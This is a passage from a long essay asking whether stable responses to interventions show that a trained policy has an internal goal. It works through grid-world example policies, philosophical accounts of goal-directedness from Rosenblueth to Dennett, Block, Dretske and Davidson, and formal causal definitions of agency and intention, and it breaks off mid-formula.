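# Does a stable response to interventions show that a trained policy has an internal goal?

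## The question, and what counts as an intervention, a channel and a stable response

A system is goal-directed if it acts for the sake of an outcome, reaching that outcome by different means as circumstances change. People are goal-directed, and machine learning researchers want to know which trained systems are too. This is hard to find out because nobody writes a goal into such a system. Developers set up a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the program's actions score well or resemble a human demonstrator's. The resulting program may contain something that represents an outcome, or it may contain only habits that happened to score well. The two can look alike as long as circumstances stay the same.

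An obvious way to tell whether a system has an internal goal or only a fixed pattern of behaviour is to disturb it by moving it, blocking its path, rewording its instructions or editing the numbers inside it while it runs. If its response keeps the same form each time, does that show that it has a goal, or could a fixed pattern produce the same response? In situations nobody has tested, a system with a goal may keep pursuing it competently, whereas one with only a fixed pattern will more often do something useless.

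### Policies, interventions and matched runs

A *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which a system turns its inputs into actions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "action selection rule". The term doesn't imply that the system has a goal. A driver who has made the same commute for years is following a policy when they brake at the red light and turn left at the petrol station.

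An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one factor while the rest stays fixed, so that any difference in behaviour comes from that change. Closing one street on the commute is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the ideal as a "surgical" change and lists conditions for it. The experimenter's act alone must set the factor. The act must affect the result only through that factor, must not share a cause with the result, and must leave the result's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a drug can break the second condition, since the act of giving it may help them even if the drug does nothing. A robot experiment can also break it if the experimenter's hand is still in the camera's view after moving a cup, because the arm may be responding to the hand.

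The disturbed run needs something to stand beside. A *matched comparison run* is the same run without the disturbance, which for the commute means the same driver at the same hour in the same weather with the street open. The *intervention response* is the difference between the two runs, in behaviour or in outcome. In the encyclopedia's notation it is

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where Y is whatever the experimenter measures, x and x′ are the two settings of the factor, and B is the background circumstances. Where chance plays a part, averages replace single values. The B matters, because the same change can have a large effect in one setting and none in another.

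In a simulator, it is easy to match two runs exactly except for the intervention. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) runs both conditions from the same random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in the simulation, so for a given seed the outcomes differ only because of the intervention. When an agent works on live software, replaying a run may not be possible. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) instead flips a fair coin at each eligible point in the agent's run, for instance to decide whether a proposed tool call is reviewed or goes straight through. This gives an average effect over many such points rather than a difference between two matched runs.

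### Channels

A *channel* is a route by which an intervention reaches the system. The commute supplies an example of each.

| Channel | What the experimenter changes | On the commute |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the sensors report | Fog hides the road signs |
| Actions | The movement, after the policy has selected it | The steering pulls to the left |
| Layout or rules of the world | Where things are, or how they behave | Roadworks close a street |
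| Instructions | The words that set the task | A passenger says "the office" instead of "work" |
| Memory | Stored notes or history | Someone alters the route in the driver's notebook |
| Activations | The network's internal values | A drink before setting off, which acts on the brain directly (and very crudely) |

The top three rows follow Gu and colleagues, whose benchmark has separate "disruptors" for observations, actions and the environment. The environment disruptor covers both moved objects and altered physics, such as stronger wind or a longer robot torso. *MAP* (2026) intervenes on the layout by moving the target object at a random step during a task, and one measure is how often the agent then searches elsewhere.

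Experimenters can also intervene on the instructions and memory of agents built on language models. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) moved key requirements of four tasks from the visible instruction to an agent's persistent memory, then added irrelevant entries, plausible but wrong ones, or contradictory versions of the same fact. All three kinds of addition lowered the agent's scores, though four tasks is a small sample.

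The last row needs three more terms. *Activations* are the values a network computes internally as it runs. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from activations, and an *activation edit* is a direct change to them. Only the edit is an intervention, because a probe doesn't change the activations it reads. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) copied activations from one robot task into a run of another, and the arm then steered toward positions from the first task.

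A single change often shows up in several places. Moving a cup alters the layout and, a moment later, what the camera reports. The channel is where the experimenter acted. (Convolutional neural networks, a design common in image processing, have parts that also go by the name of channels. A *CNN channel* is one feature map in such a network, and has nothing to do with the routes in the table.)

### Two hypotheses

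As a working definition, an *internal goal* is a state that represents an outcome, combines with information about the situation to select actions, and changes behaviour in many situations when it is changed. For example, a driver going to the office has that destination in mind. If the destination changes to the airport, the driver will act differently at dozens of junctions, including ones they have never gone through on the way to an airport. A photograph of the office on the dashboard also represents the office, but it isn't an internal goal because it doesn't affect where the driver goes.

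The rival hypothesis is a *fixed behavioural pattern*, which contains no state that represents an outcome. The pattern can be an *action sequence*, which is a set series of movements, such as taking the second left and then driving straight for two miles without looking. It can also be a *reactive rule*, which links an action to an observation, such as turning left at the petrol station. An action sequence fails after one wrong turn, but a reactive rule recovers whenever the petrol station comes back into view, and that recovery can look like the pursuit of a goal.

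*First return, then explore* (2020) points out that the Atari video games, long a standard test for learning systems, are deterministic, so a policy can score well by memorising either a fixed sequence of actions or a mapping from states to actions. An algorithm called the Brute exploited this by finding good action sequences and repeating them. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), it averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network method. The remedy, called "sticky actions", was an intervention on actions in which the game ignores the current action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. The Brute fails under small random disturbances of this sort.

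Reactive rules are harder to detect. Some examples come from *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot arm's movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models by moving the requested object away from its place in training. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place, and the sixth reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene then showed that some models followed a "scene shortcut", going to the place they associated with the scene whichever object was named, and others followed an "instruction shortcut", going to where the named object used to be.

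Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found with one of the same models that visual feedback guides these movements, so they are not blind replays. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped the target with another object and shifted that object as well, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine runs. The arm was still going to whichever object had taken the target's old place.

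### What "stable" can mean

To call a response stable is ambiguous, and the ambiguity does real damage here, because different readings support different hypotheses.

*Stable action* means that the system makes the same movements whatever changes, so the outcome varies. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example with robot models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard version of a benchmark. They moved the target object, removed it, or replaced it with an unrelated one, and they also replaced the instruction with strings like "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm followed nearly the same path each time, and even closed on empty air where a bottle of salad dressing had been. Its action was stable across two channels, layout and instructions, which is evidence of a fixed pattern.

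However, it does so only where the change calls for different movements. A driver who hears "the office" instead of "work" should drive the same way. The central distinction in Chen and colleagues' work is between a *nuisance* change, which leaves the familiar action correct, and a *counterfactual* change, which requires a different one. They examined 291 runs in which the familiar behaviour should no longer have been right, and the robot still followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of them.

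*Stable outcome* means that the system reaches the same result after different changes by varying its movements. The driver comes to the closed street, takes another route, and still arrives. This is evidence of something goal-like, though how strong the evidence is remains a separate question.

A factor has a *stable effect* if it changes behaviour by the same amount whichever channel carries it. Suppose a driver slows from 60 to 50 miles an hour on seeing rain, and does the same on hearing a forecast of rain. The natural explanation is that both sources feed a single internal estimate of how wet the road is. That estimate is a shared internal variable, but it concerns the driver's situation rather than the destination, and a driver with no destination could have it.

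A similar problem arises in research on chimpanzees. The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed testing whether an ape that steals food through an opaque tunnel, where a competitor can't see it, is also more likely to choose a silent trapdoor, where the competitor can't hear it. A link between the two choices would suggest that one variable influences both, such as a belief about what the competitor notices. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a non-mental notion like "detection" would link them equally well, since even litmus paper, which has no mind, detects things. Andrews is discussing mindreading rather than goals, but the argument applies to both, because finding that two channels feed one variable does not establish what the variable stands for.

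### Three policies on a grid

A grid of 5 by 5 squares is enough to show how these readings come apart. The agent starts at (1,1), the bottom left, and the goal is at (5,5), the top right, with the column given first. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it is. Three hand-written policies run on the grid:

- S plays right four times, then up four times, and takes in nothing.
- R goes right, or up if it cannot go right.
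- G takes in its own position, the walls and the goal, computes a shortest route after every step, and prefers right to up where routes tie.

Without intervention, all three take the same eight-move route, one of 70 shortest routes. No number of undisturbed runs would therefore be enough to tell them apart, but four interventions can help.

| Intervention | Channel | S | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
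| After two moves, shift the agent to (1,3) | Layout | Fails, ends at (3,5) | Reaches goal | Reaches goal |
| Put a wall at (4,1) | Layout | Fails, ends at (3,5) | Reaches goal | Reaches goal |
| Replace the first action with "left" | Actions | Fails, ends at (4,5) | Reaches goal | Reaches goal |
| Move the goal to (1,5) | Layout | Fails, ends at (5,5) | Fails, ends at (5,5) | Reaches goal |

S fails every time. After the shift, for example, it still has two moves right and four moves up to make. These take it to the top edge in column 3 and leave it bumping against the boundary.

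R is the interesting one. It recovers from the shift, gets round the wall and makes up for the wasted move, and in those three tests its path is the same as G's, square for square. Yet nothing in R stands for (5,5). The rule carries the agent right until something stops it and then up, so on an open grid it ends in the top right corner, and the goal happened to be there. Only moving the goal gives R away. *EVOKE* (2026) uses the term "goal intervention" for a change of this type, which replaces the goal and holds the state, the history and the available actions fixed. (The grid tests of Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *Introducing Project Telos*, include the same kinds of change.)

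R also succeeds under interventions on a third channel, observations. If the sensor reports the agent two rows higher than it is for the whole run, R still reaches (5,5) because it doesn't use coordinates, and S reaches it too. G computes its route from the false reading and stops at (5,3). G, the only policy with a goal, is the only one that fails, because a goal has to be combined with information about the situation, and here that information is wrong. R therefore reaches the goal under interventions on layout, actions and observations without any state that represents the goal.

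The result depends on what the experimenter measures and where the wall is placed. If Y is the agent's final square, R's response is zero in all four rows of the table, including the one where it fails. If Y is success, R's response is zero in only three rows. A wall at (4,1) leaves R a way up, but a wall at (5,3) would trap R at (5,2), where it could only keep pushing against the wall, while G would go around. An experimenter who tried only the wall at (4,1) would therefore overestimate R's ability to get around walls.

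A trained network may have learned its response to a disturbance case by case if the disturbance falls within the *training distribution*, the range of situations the network was trained on. The open grid has 600 pairings of a position with a different goal square, and a policy that had memorised a good move for each would pass the shift, the "left" and the moved goal. Researchers also can't tell whether a trained network has an internal goal just by inspecting it, the way they can with S, R and G. They therefore sometimes check whether a test gives the right answer by using a *known-objective system*, one that they built or trained to have a stated objective.

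A fourth policy steps toward whatever green square is in view, moving sideways first, and vertically when a sideways step is impossible or unnecessary. If the goal is green, this policy passes all four tests in the table, including the moved-goal test that R failed, even though it is a reactive rule.

The next intervention recolours the goal blue and puts a green tile at (1,5), and the policy goes to the tile. Researchers have found similar policies in trained agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze. To separate colour from shape, it then offered them a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem.

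But recolouring shows only that the policy tracks green. A system with an internal goal of reaching green squares would also go to the tile. We can separate that system from the reactive rule by leaving the goal green and hiding it after two moves. The rule then has nothing to respond to, while a system that holds a state for "the green square at (5,5)" can keep heading there. The wall at (5,3) also separates them, because getting round it requires a step that brings the agent no closer to green, and the rule never takes such a step.

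## Philosophical accounts of what having a goal consists in

Moving the goal exposed policy R on the grid, and hiding it would expose the policy that steps toward green. Suppose a trained agent passes both tests and every other test anyone devises. Perhaps it then has a goal by definition, because having a goal is just behaving that way. Or perhaps passing is only evidence of something further, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates what makes something goal-directed from how we can tell, and argues that the philosopher Ernest Nagel ran the two together. The distinction matters for what researchers should do next, because if having a goal is just a matter of behaviour, nothing they find inside the network could show that the agent lacks one.

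### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

Behavioural accounts took their modern form when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied the word "purpose" to machines as well as animals. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its designer had a purpose, because its movement has no specific final condition. They held that purposeful behaviour requires *negative feedback*, which means that signals from the goal reach the system and the remaining error controls what it does next. Feedback can also make a machine overcorrect, so that it swings further each time and misses the goal. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum,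 whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to their mouth.

On this account G pursues (5,5) and R does not, because only G gets any signal from the goal.

Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961) put more weight on the pattern of behaviour than on signals from a target. The relevant patterns are *persistence*, which is returning to a course toward an outcome after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, which is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The outcome is stable in both cases, so on these accounts an experimenter who shifts an agent or blocks its path is testing for goal-directedness itself.

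The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any side, though hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel excluded it by requiring that the parts of the system be able to vary independently. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because, once it is disconnected from the engine, its arms can turn at any speed whatever the engine's speed. The marble doesn't meet it because the laws of motion tie its displacement to the force that corrects it, so nobody could disconnect the two. But R also meets the condition, because someone could disconnect its wall sensor from its movements.

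Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both features into numbers. Their measures are

persistence = (g/n − c) / (1 − c)

plasticity = 1/s

where n is the number of moves, g is how many of them go toward the goal, and c is the share that would do so by chance. To get s, they plot path length against starting distance and take the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1 on both.

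They tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, and on a person who slid a finger over a metal plate 40 times to find a hidden source of heat. The bacteria's persistence was around 0.04 in most of the channel, which is barely better than chance, while the person's ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances. On plasticity the order reversed: 0.71 or 0.50 for the bacteria, depending on which line across the channel counted as the goal, and 0.18 for the person. Lee and McShea don't make much of the comparison, because the two set-ups were so different. They do conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. (Only bacteria that reached the line counted toward the plasticity figures. This may flatter them, since a bacterium on a long detour was more likely to run out of time.)

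From any of the grid's 24 squares other than (5,5), R moves only right and up, so every move takes it closer to (5,5) and its path is as short as possible. With distance counted in moves, R and G both score 1 for plasticity, and 1 for persistence wherever that measure is defined. When the goal moves to (1,5), four of R's eight moves from the start take it away from the goal. R's persistence drops to −0.6, and it has no plasticity score because it never reaches the new goal.

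This counts against treating persistence and plasticity toward one fixed target as sufficient for having a goal. It doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who need to know beforehand where the goal is, assume that it stays roughly in place, and deny that any score settles whether a system is goal-directed. Persistence and plasticity don't seem to be necessary either. As Okasha notes, people often pursue a goal fleetingly, get distracted or give up, and we still think they had the goal.

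### Scheffler's cat

Israel Scheffler raised the classic objections to the behavioural accounts in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). People have searched for the philosopher's stone, which does not exist, so no signal from it can have guided them. If purpose requires signals from the goal, their search had no purpose, which is absurd. The same objection applies to a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

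A goal can also exist without being reached. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat reaches no outcome, let alone the same one by several routes. It would go after a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, so its crouching doesn't show which one it was waiting for.

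Tugby shows that counterexamples keep arising to the natural reply, which is to define the goal by what the cat would do in other circumstances. This reply should interest experimenters because an intervention makes one of those circumstances actual, for example by supplying the mouse. Suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared, and that the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it was waiting for one all along. Similarly, if a hawk tries to kill its prey but systematically misses and only wounds it, a definition based on what the hawk would do wrongly makes wounding its goal.

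Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't fix the definition, because the possible obstacles can't all be listed. If an obstacle is just whatever stops the outcome, the definition becomes trivial, since it is always true that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of the system that explains why it would behave in certain ways, rather than consisting in its behaving in those ways.

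Even if one doubts this metaphysical claim, the salmon example suggests that an intervention may change the goal it was meant to test. If an experimenter adds an object to the scene and the agent abandons its old target, the agent may never have had that target, or the new object may have replaced it. Removing the object and seeing whether the agent goes back would help, though it wouldn't settle the matter. The cream example raises a similar problem for choice tests. A cat may spend the afternoon waiting for a mouse and still pick cream when it can have either, so its choice may not reveal what its goal was while it waited.

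### The intentional stance

Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), describes two views of what it is to have a belief. On the realist view, having a belief is an objective internal matter, like being infected with a virus, and an observer can guess at it from outside. On the other view, it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on who is judging. Dennett tries to keep something of both, arguing that beliefs and goals are real patterns but that one can see them only by using a particular strategy of prediction.

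An opponent could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett calls the third strategy the *intentional stance*: treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his account, a system has beliefs and goals if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and nothing further has to be true of its internal workings. Stability under disturbance is central to this account, since a pattern that random disturbances destroyed would be useless for prediction. But the strategy must also improve on the predictions we could make without it, which it fails to do when we assume that a lectern wants to stay exactly where it is.

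Thermostats are the hard case. We can correctly predict when a thermostat will close its switch by saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees and perceives that the room is colder, but we can also predict this from the bending of a metal strip. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case and sees no sharp line between it and us. But its "goal" has very little content. With different connections, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the device itself makes its goal concern temperature. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer such substitutions are possible.

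Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that the animal wants food unites facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. By this standard a simple thermostat has no goal, because a single mechanism, its metal strip, explains every closing of the switch.

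R is much like the thermostat. Assuming that R wants to reach (5,5) predicts its moves on the open grid but not at the wall that traps it, whereas R's one-line rule predicts every move. Attributing the goal to G works better. It even predicts G's failure under the false sensor reading, because an agent that believed the reading would also stop short. G's program would predict its behavior equally well, but a description of that program has to mention the goal.

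So Dennett's account separates R from G, provided that somebody has tried enough situations.

### Block's table

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaving sensibly, in however many situations, is not enough to make something intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold an hour's sensible conversation without working anything out, because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into the hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine seems intelligent to the judge, but Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster and credited its replies to the programmers.

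One could build such a machine for the grid. Its lookup table would need only 600 entries for the open grid. If each of the 23 squares other than the agent's and the goal's may or may not hold a wall, the table would need 600 × 2²³ entries, or about 5 billion. At two bits per move, it would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A policy that looked up its moves in this table would match G exactly under every possible change to position, walls and goal.

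Yet the table policy would lack an internal goal on the working definition. It matches the whole observation against the table and reads off a move. Altering one entry changes what it does in one situation, and it contains no state that an experimenter could alter to redirect it in many. Since the table and G pass exactly the same behavioural tests, those tests cannot distinguish them. For any finite set of tests of limited length, some table passes them all.

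A behaviourist can accept the conclusion and say that the table-reader has a goal too, since it does whatever a system with a goal would do. A more common reply is that the conversational version is physically impossible, because it would need more entries than the universe has particles. Block answered that he was asking what intelligence consists in, and for that purpose the machine only needs to be possible in principle.

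For someone who only wants evidence, however, the number of possible tests matters a lot. If the tests are a random sample from a pool far larger than the network could store, and the agent passes nearly all of them, then stored answers are a poor explanation of its success. A simple rule could still explain it. R, for example, handles all 24 starting squares with a single line of instructions. Okasha describes a similar case in *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and appear to have planned the route. But experiments indicate that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its view.

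### Accounts that require an inner cause

If G and the table behave alike, the difference must lie in what produces the behaviour. Okasha thinks this is the best hope for showing that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world. The most promising common feature of goal-directed systems is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the outcome and helps cause the behaviour. Appealing to representation also meets Scheffler's objection, because a person can represent the philosopher's stone whether or not it exists, and a cat can represent a mouse when none appears.

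In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske explains what makes an inner state a representation, starting from the difference between having a meaning and having effects because of that meaning. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, and the word she is singing means something, but the meaning plays no part in the shattering. A state *indicates* a condition if it reliably varies with it, as the bend of a metal strip varies with temperature. Learning can connect the state to a movement because of what the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that condition, it can misrepresent the condition, and its content helps to explain the movement. For a goal, Dretske also requires a state that makes some outcome rewarding, which explains why the movements that led to that outcome were learned.

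An engineer made the connection in a thermostat, so the engineer's purposes explain it. The same is true of G, which somebody wrote by hand. The case for having a goal would be stronger for a network that learned to do what G does, because training strengthens connections that improve the score.

A network may end up representing something other than what training rewarded. Okasha describes a biological parallel in freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, a reward for reaching the goal can produce a policy that tracks the colour green.

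On Dretske's account, if two networks had identical weights but one was trained and the other was assembled by a freak accident, only the trained one would have representations. Both would still respond identically to every intervention on their inputs or internals. If that is right, no test on a finished network could be enough to show that it has representations, and researchers would also need its training record. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and the difference in history seems not to matter for predicting what the networks will do.

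Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) draws a distinction that doesn't depend on history. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. For Davidson, the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. For example, a driver might know that the coast road is quicker today but take it without thinking, as they do every day. The driver has a reason to take the coast road, but that reason didn't cause them to take it.

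Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining leads to the garden. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on in the same way, that is some evidence for the second explanation.

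The equivalent in a neural network is information that a probe can read and that the policy never uses. It fits the behaviour, like the photograph of the office on the dashboard. To find out whether it is a cause, researchers have to change it and see what happens. (Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for animals pursue the same idea from outside, by requiring that an action depend on the current value of its outcome and on its power to produce it.)

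An internal state can cause behavior without causing it in the way a goal would. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope. The thought so unnerves the climber that their grip loosens, and the man falls. The desire caused the fall, but the climber did not drop him on purpose. An activation edit that makes an agent miss its target might similarly work by disrupting the network generally. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the edited agent went competently to a different target.

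An account of goals can also add conditions other than inner causes. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require that behaviour start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end meaningfully, for instance when the system registers success or gives up for good reason. How behaviour ends is worth examining because persistence tests rarely cover it. If the run continues after arrival, G stops at (5,5), while R keeps pushing against the top edge.

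### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

All of these accounts allow that there can be a fact about which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticise maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. This measure scores how well a system's actions fit the hypothesis that it is optimising a given objective.

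Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern a mouse in a maze that may or may not be after cheese. If the cheese is removed, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random steps reach the hole as surely as deliberate ones. The goal can also be described more or less specifically. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, even cream cheese, and it might want to eat now or to claim the cheese and eat later. Adding a detail to the description of a goal makes it a different goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system and does not reveal an underlying property of the system.

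Looking inside doesn't help, in their view, because different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and then trained a further classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This seems to me the weakest part of their case — 

those networks only sort data points into classes. They take no actions, so they have no outcome to pursue, and failing to read a task from raw weights tells us little about what activations contain.

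Intervention answers most of the rest. Each mouse example describes a single set-up in which nothing the mouse does could reveal what it wants, but an experimenter can change the set-up. They can put the cheese back, or put the mouse somewhere it can avoid the black hole. To find out how specific the mouse's goal is, they can swap cheddar for mozzarella, or offer cheese that the mouse can only eat tomorrow. Wherever two candidate goals call for different behaviour, an experimenter can in principle tell them apart by intervening.

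The list of candidates never ends, so a result always holds relative to the alternatives that researchers compared. That doesn't make the result subjective. Two people using a ruler marked in millimetres will agree on the length of a table, even though the ruler can't measure a difference of a hundredth of a millimetre. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

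Smith and colleagues' argument is stronger as a warning that some systems may have no precise goal to find. A mouse that has only ever seen yellow cheese may be searching for something yellow, and there may be no answer to whether it "really" wants cheese until it encounters cheese of another color or something else yellow. Smith and colleagues think the beliefs and goals of current language models might be underdetermined in this way.

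R and G are simple enough that each account can be applied to them directly. The entry for Davidson uses only the distinction between a reason that fits an action and a reason that causes it, because Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires.

| Account | Policy R | Policy G |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No goal, because no signal from the goal reaches it | Has a goal, because the remaining route controls each move |
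| Persistence and plasticity | Has the goal of reaching (5,5), over a narrow range of disturbances | Has a goal, over a wider range that includes moved goals |
| Intentional stance | A goal at most in the thermostat's sense, because a simple rule predicts it better | Has a goal, which predicts its mistakes as well as its successes |
| Inner representation (Dretske) | No goal, because its states indicate only walls and edges | Represents the goal for its programmer's purposes; a trained equivalent could do so for its own |
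| Inner cause (Davidson) | "To reach (5,5)" fits its moves but does not cause them | The state that stands for the goal causes its moves |
| No objective measure (Rajcic and Søgaard) | Depends on the model and the candidate goals that the observer chooses | Depends on the same choices |

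## Formal definitions of a goal that use interventions

A formal definition of a goal specifies a calculation, including what an experimenter should change and record, so two people who apply it to policy R should reach the same verdict. Overlapping groups of researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College London have produced several such definitions. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance, but they give different verdicts about R and G.

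### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision in which arrows show what affects what. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A mouse stands on the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese is on the right square with probability 0.9 and on the left square otherwise. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise.

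The diagram has three nodes. A square represents the mouse's decision to go left or right. An arrow runs from the square to a circle, which represents where the mouse ends up. A second arrow runs from the circle to a diamond, which represents the mouse's *utility*, a number measuring how good the outcome is (here 1 with cheese and 0 without). The diagram comes with probabilities for the circle and the diamond, and the mouse's policy supplies those for the square. Going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time.

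Anyone who draws the diamond has already assumed that the mouse has a goal. For R and G, the question is whether there should be a diamond at all.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

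In the test of the mouse, each of the three nodes has a *mechanism*, which sets how that node depends on the others. The circle's mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice, the diamond's is how often the cheese is on the right, and the square's is the mouse's decision rule. The informative intervention is to change a mechanism for all runs and let the mouse learn of the change. Shoving the mouse leftward on a single run gives it no chance to revise its rule, because it has already settled on one by then. If the cheese is now usually on the left, going left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves. If both change at once, it should go right, as it did before either change.

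The procedure also identifies the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, lets the mouse learn this, and then changes the ice again. A mouse that wanted cheese no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, while one that wanted to be on the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting its behavior.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, mainly that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism, that they break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility. An experimenter who didn't record colour could make the same mistake about a policy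 that tracks green.

A policy that stopped learning when training ended is a hard case. Suppose the controls on the grid are swapped, so that choosing "right" causes a move to the left. R senses no wall on its right, so it keeps choosing "right" and pushes against the left edge at (1,1) forever. G does the same, because it takes the walls and the goal as input but chooses its moves as if the controls worked normally. Since neither policy adapts, they don't count as agents.

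Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most policies trained by reward (*reinforcement learning*), because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes.

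If the test includes the training process, a policy can pass it without having an internal goal. A network trained on open grids with the goal always at (5,5) may well learn R. With the goal always at (1,5), the same training would teach it to go up. R and its training together therefore adapt to the goal's location, even though nothing in R represents (5,5). Passing the test only confirms that training responds to reward.

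Yet G does respond when the goal moves, which could mean either that its policy has changed or that the same policy has received a different input. If the goal's position counts as an observation, the policy is the same as before. If the position counts as part of the set-up, and a policy assigns a move to each square in that set-up, then the policy has changed, because the move at (1,1) is now up instead of right. Under the second description, G is an agent and R is not. MacDermott and colleagues raise this objection to *Discovering Agents*. They argue that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

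The second description seems more useful for a frozen network because it concerns whether the network uses information about changed circumstances during a run. But the lookup-table policy, which always moves as G does, also passes under that description.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what a system would do if the outcome were guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start it. He therefore intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

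To state this formally, let π be the policy the system follows, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The experimenter fixes Y at the values it would have under π, whichever policy the system then follows. The system has a *subjective intention* to cause Y if, by its own beliefs and utilities,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed

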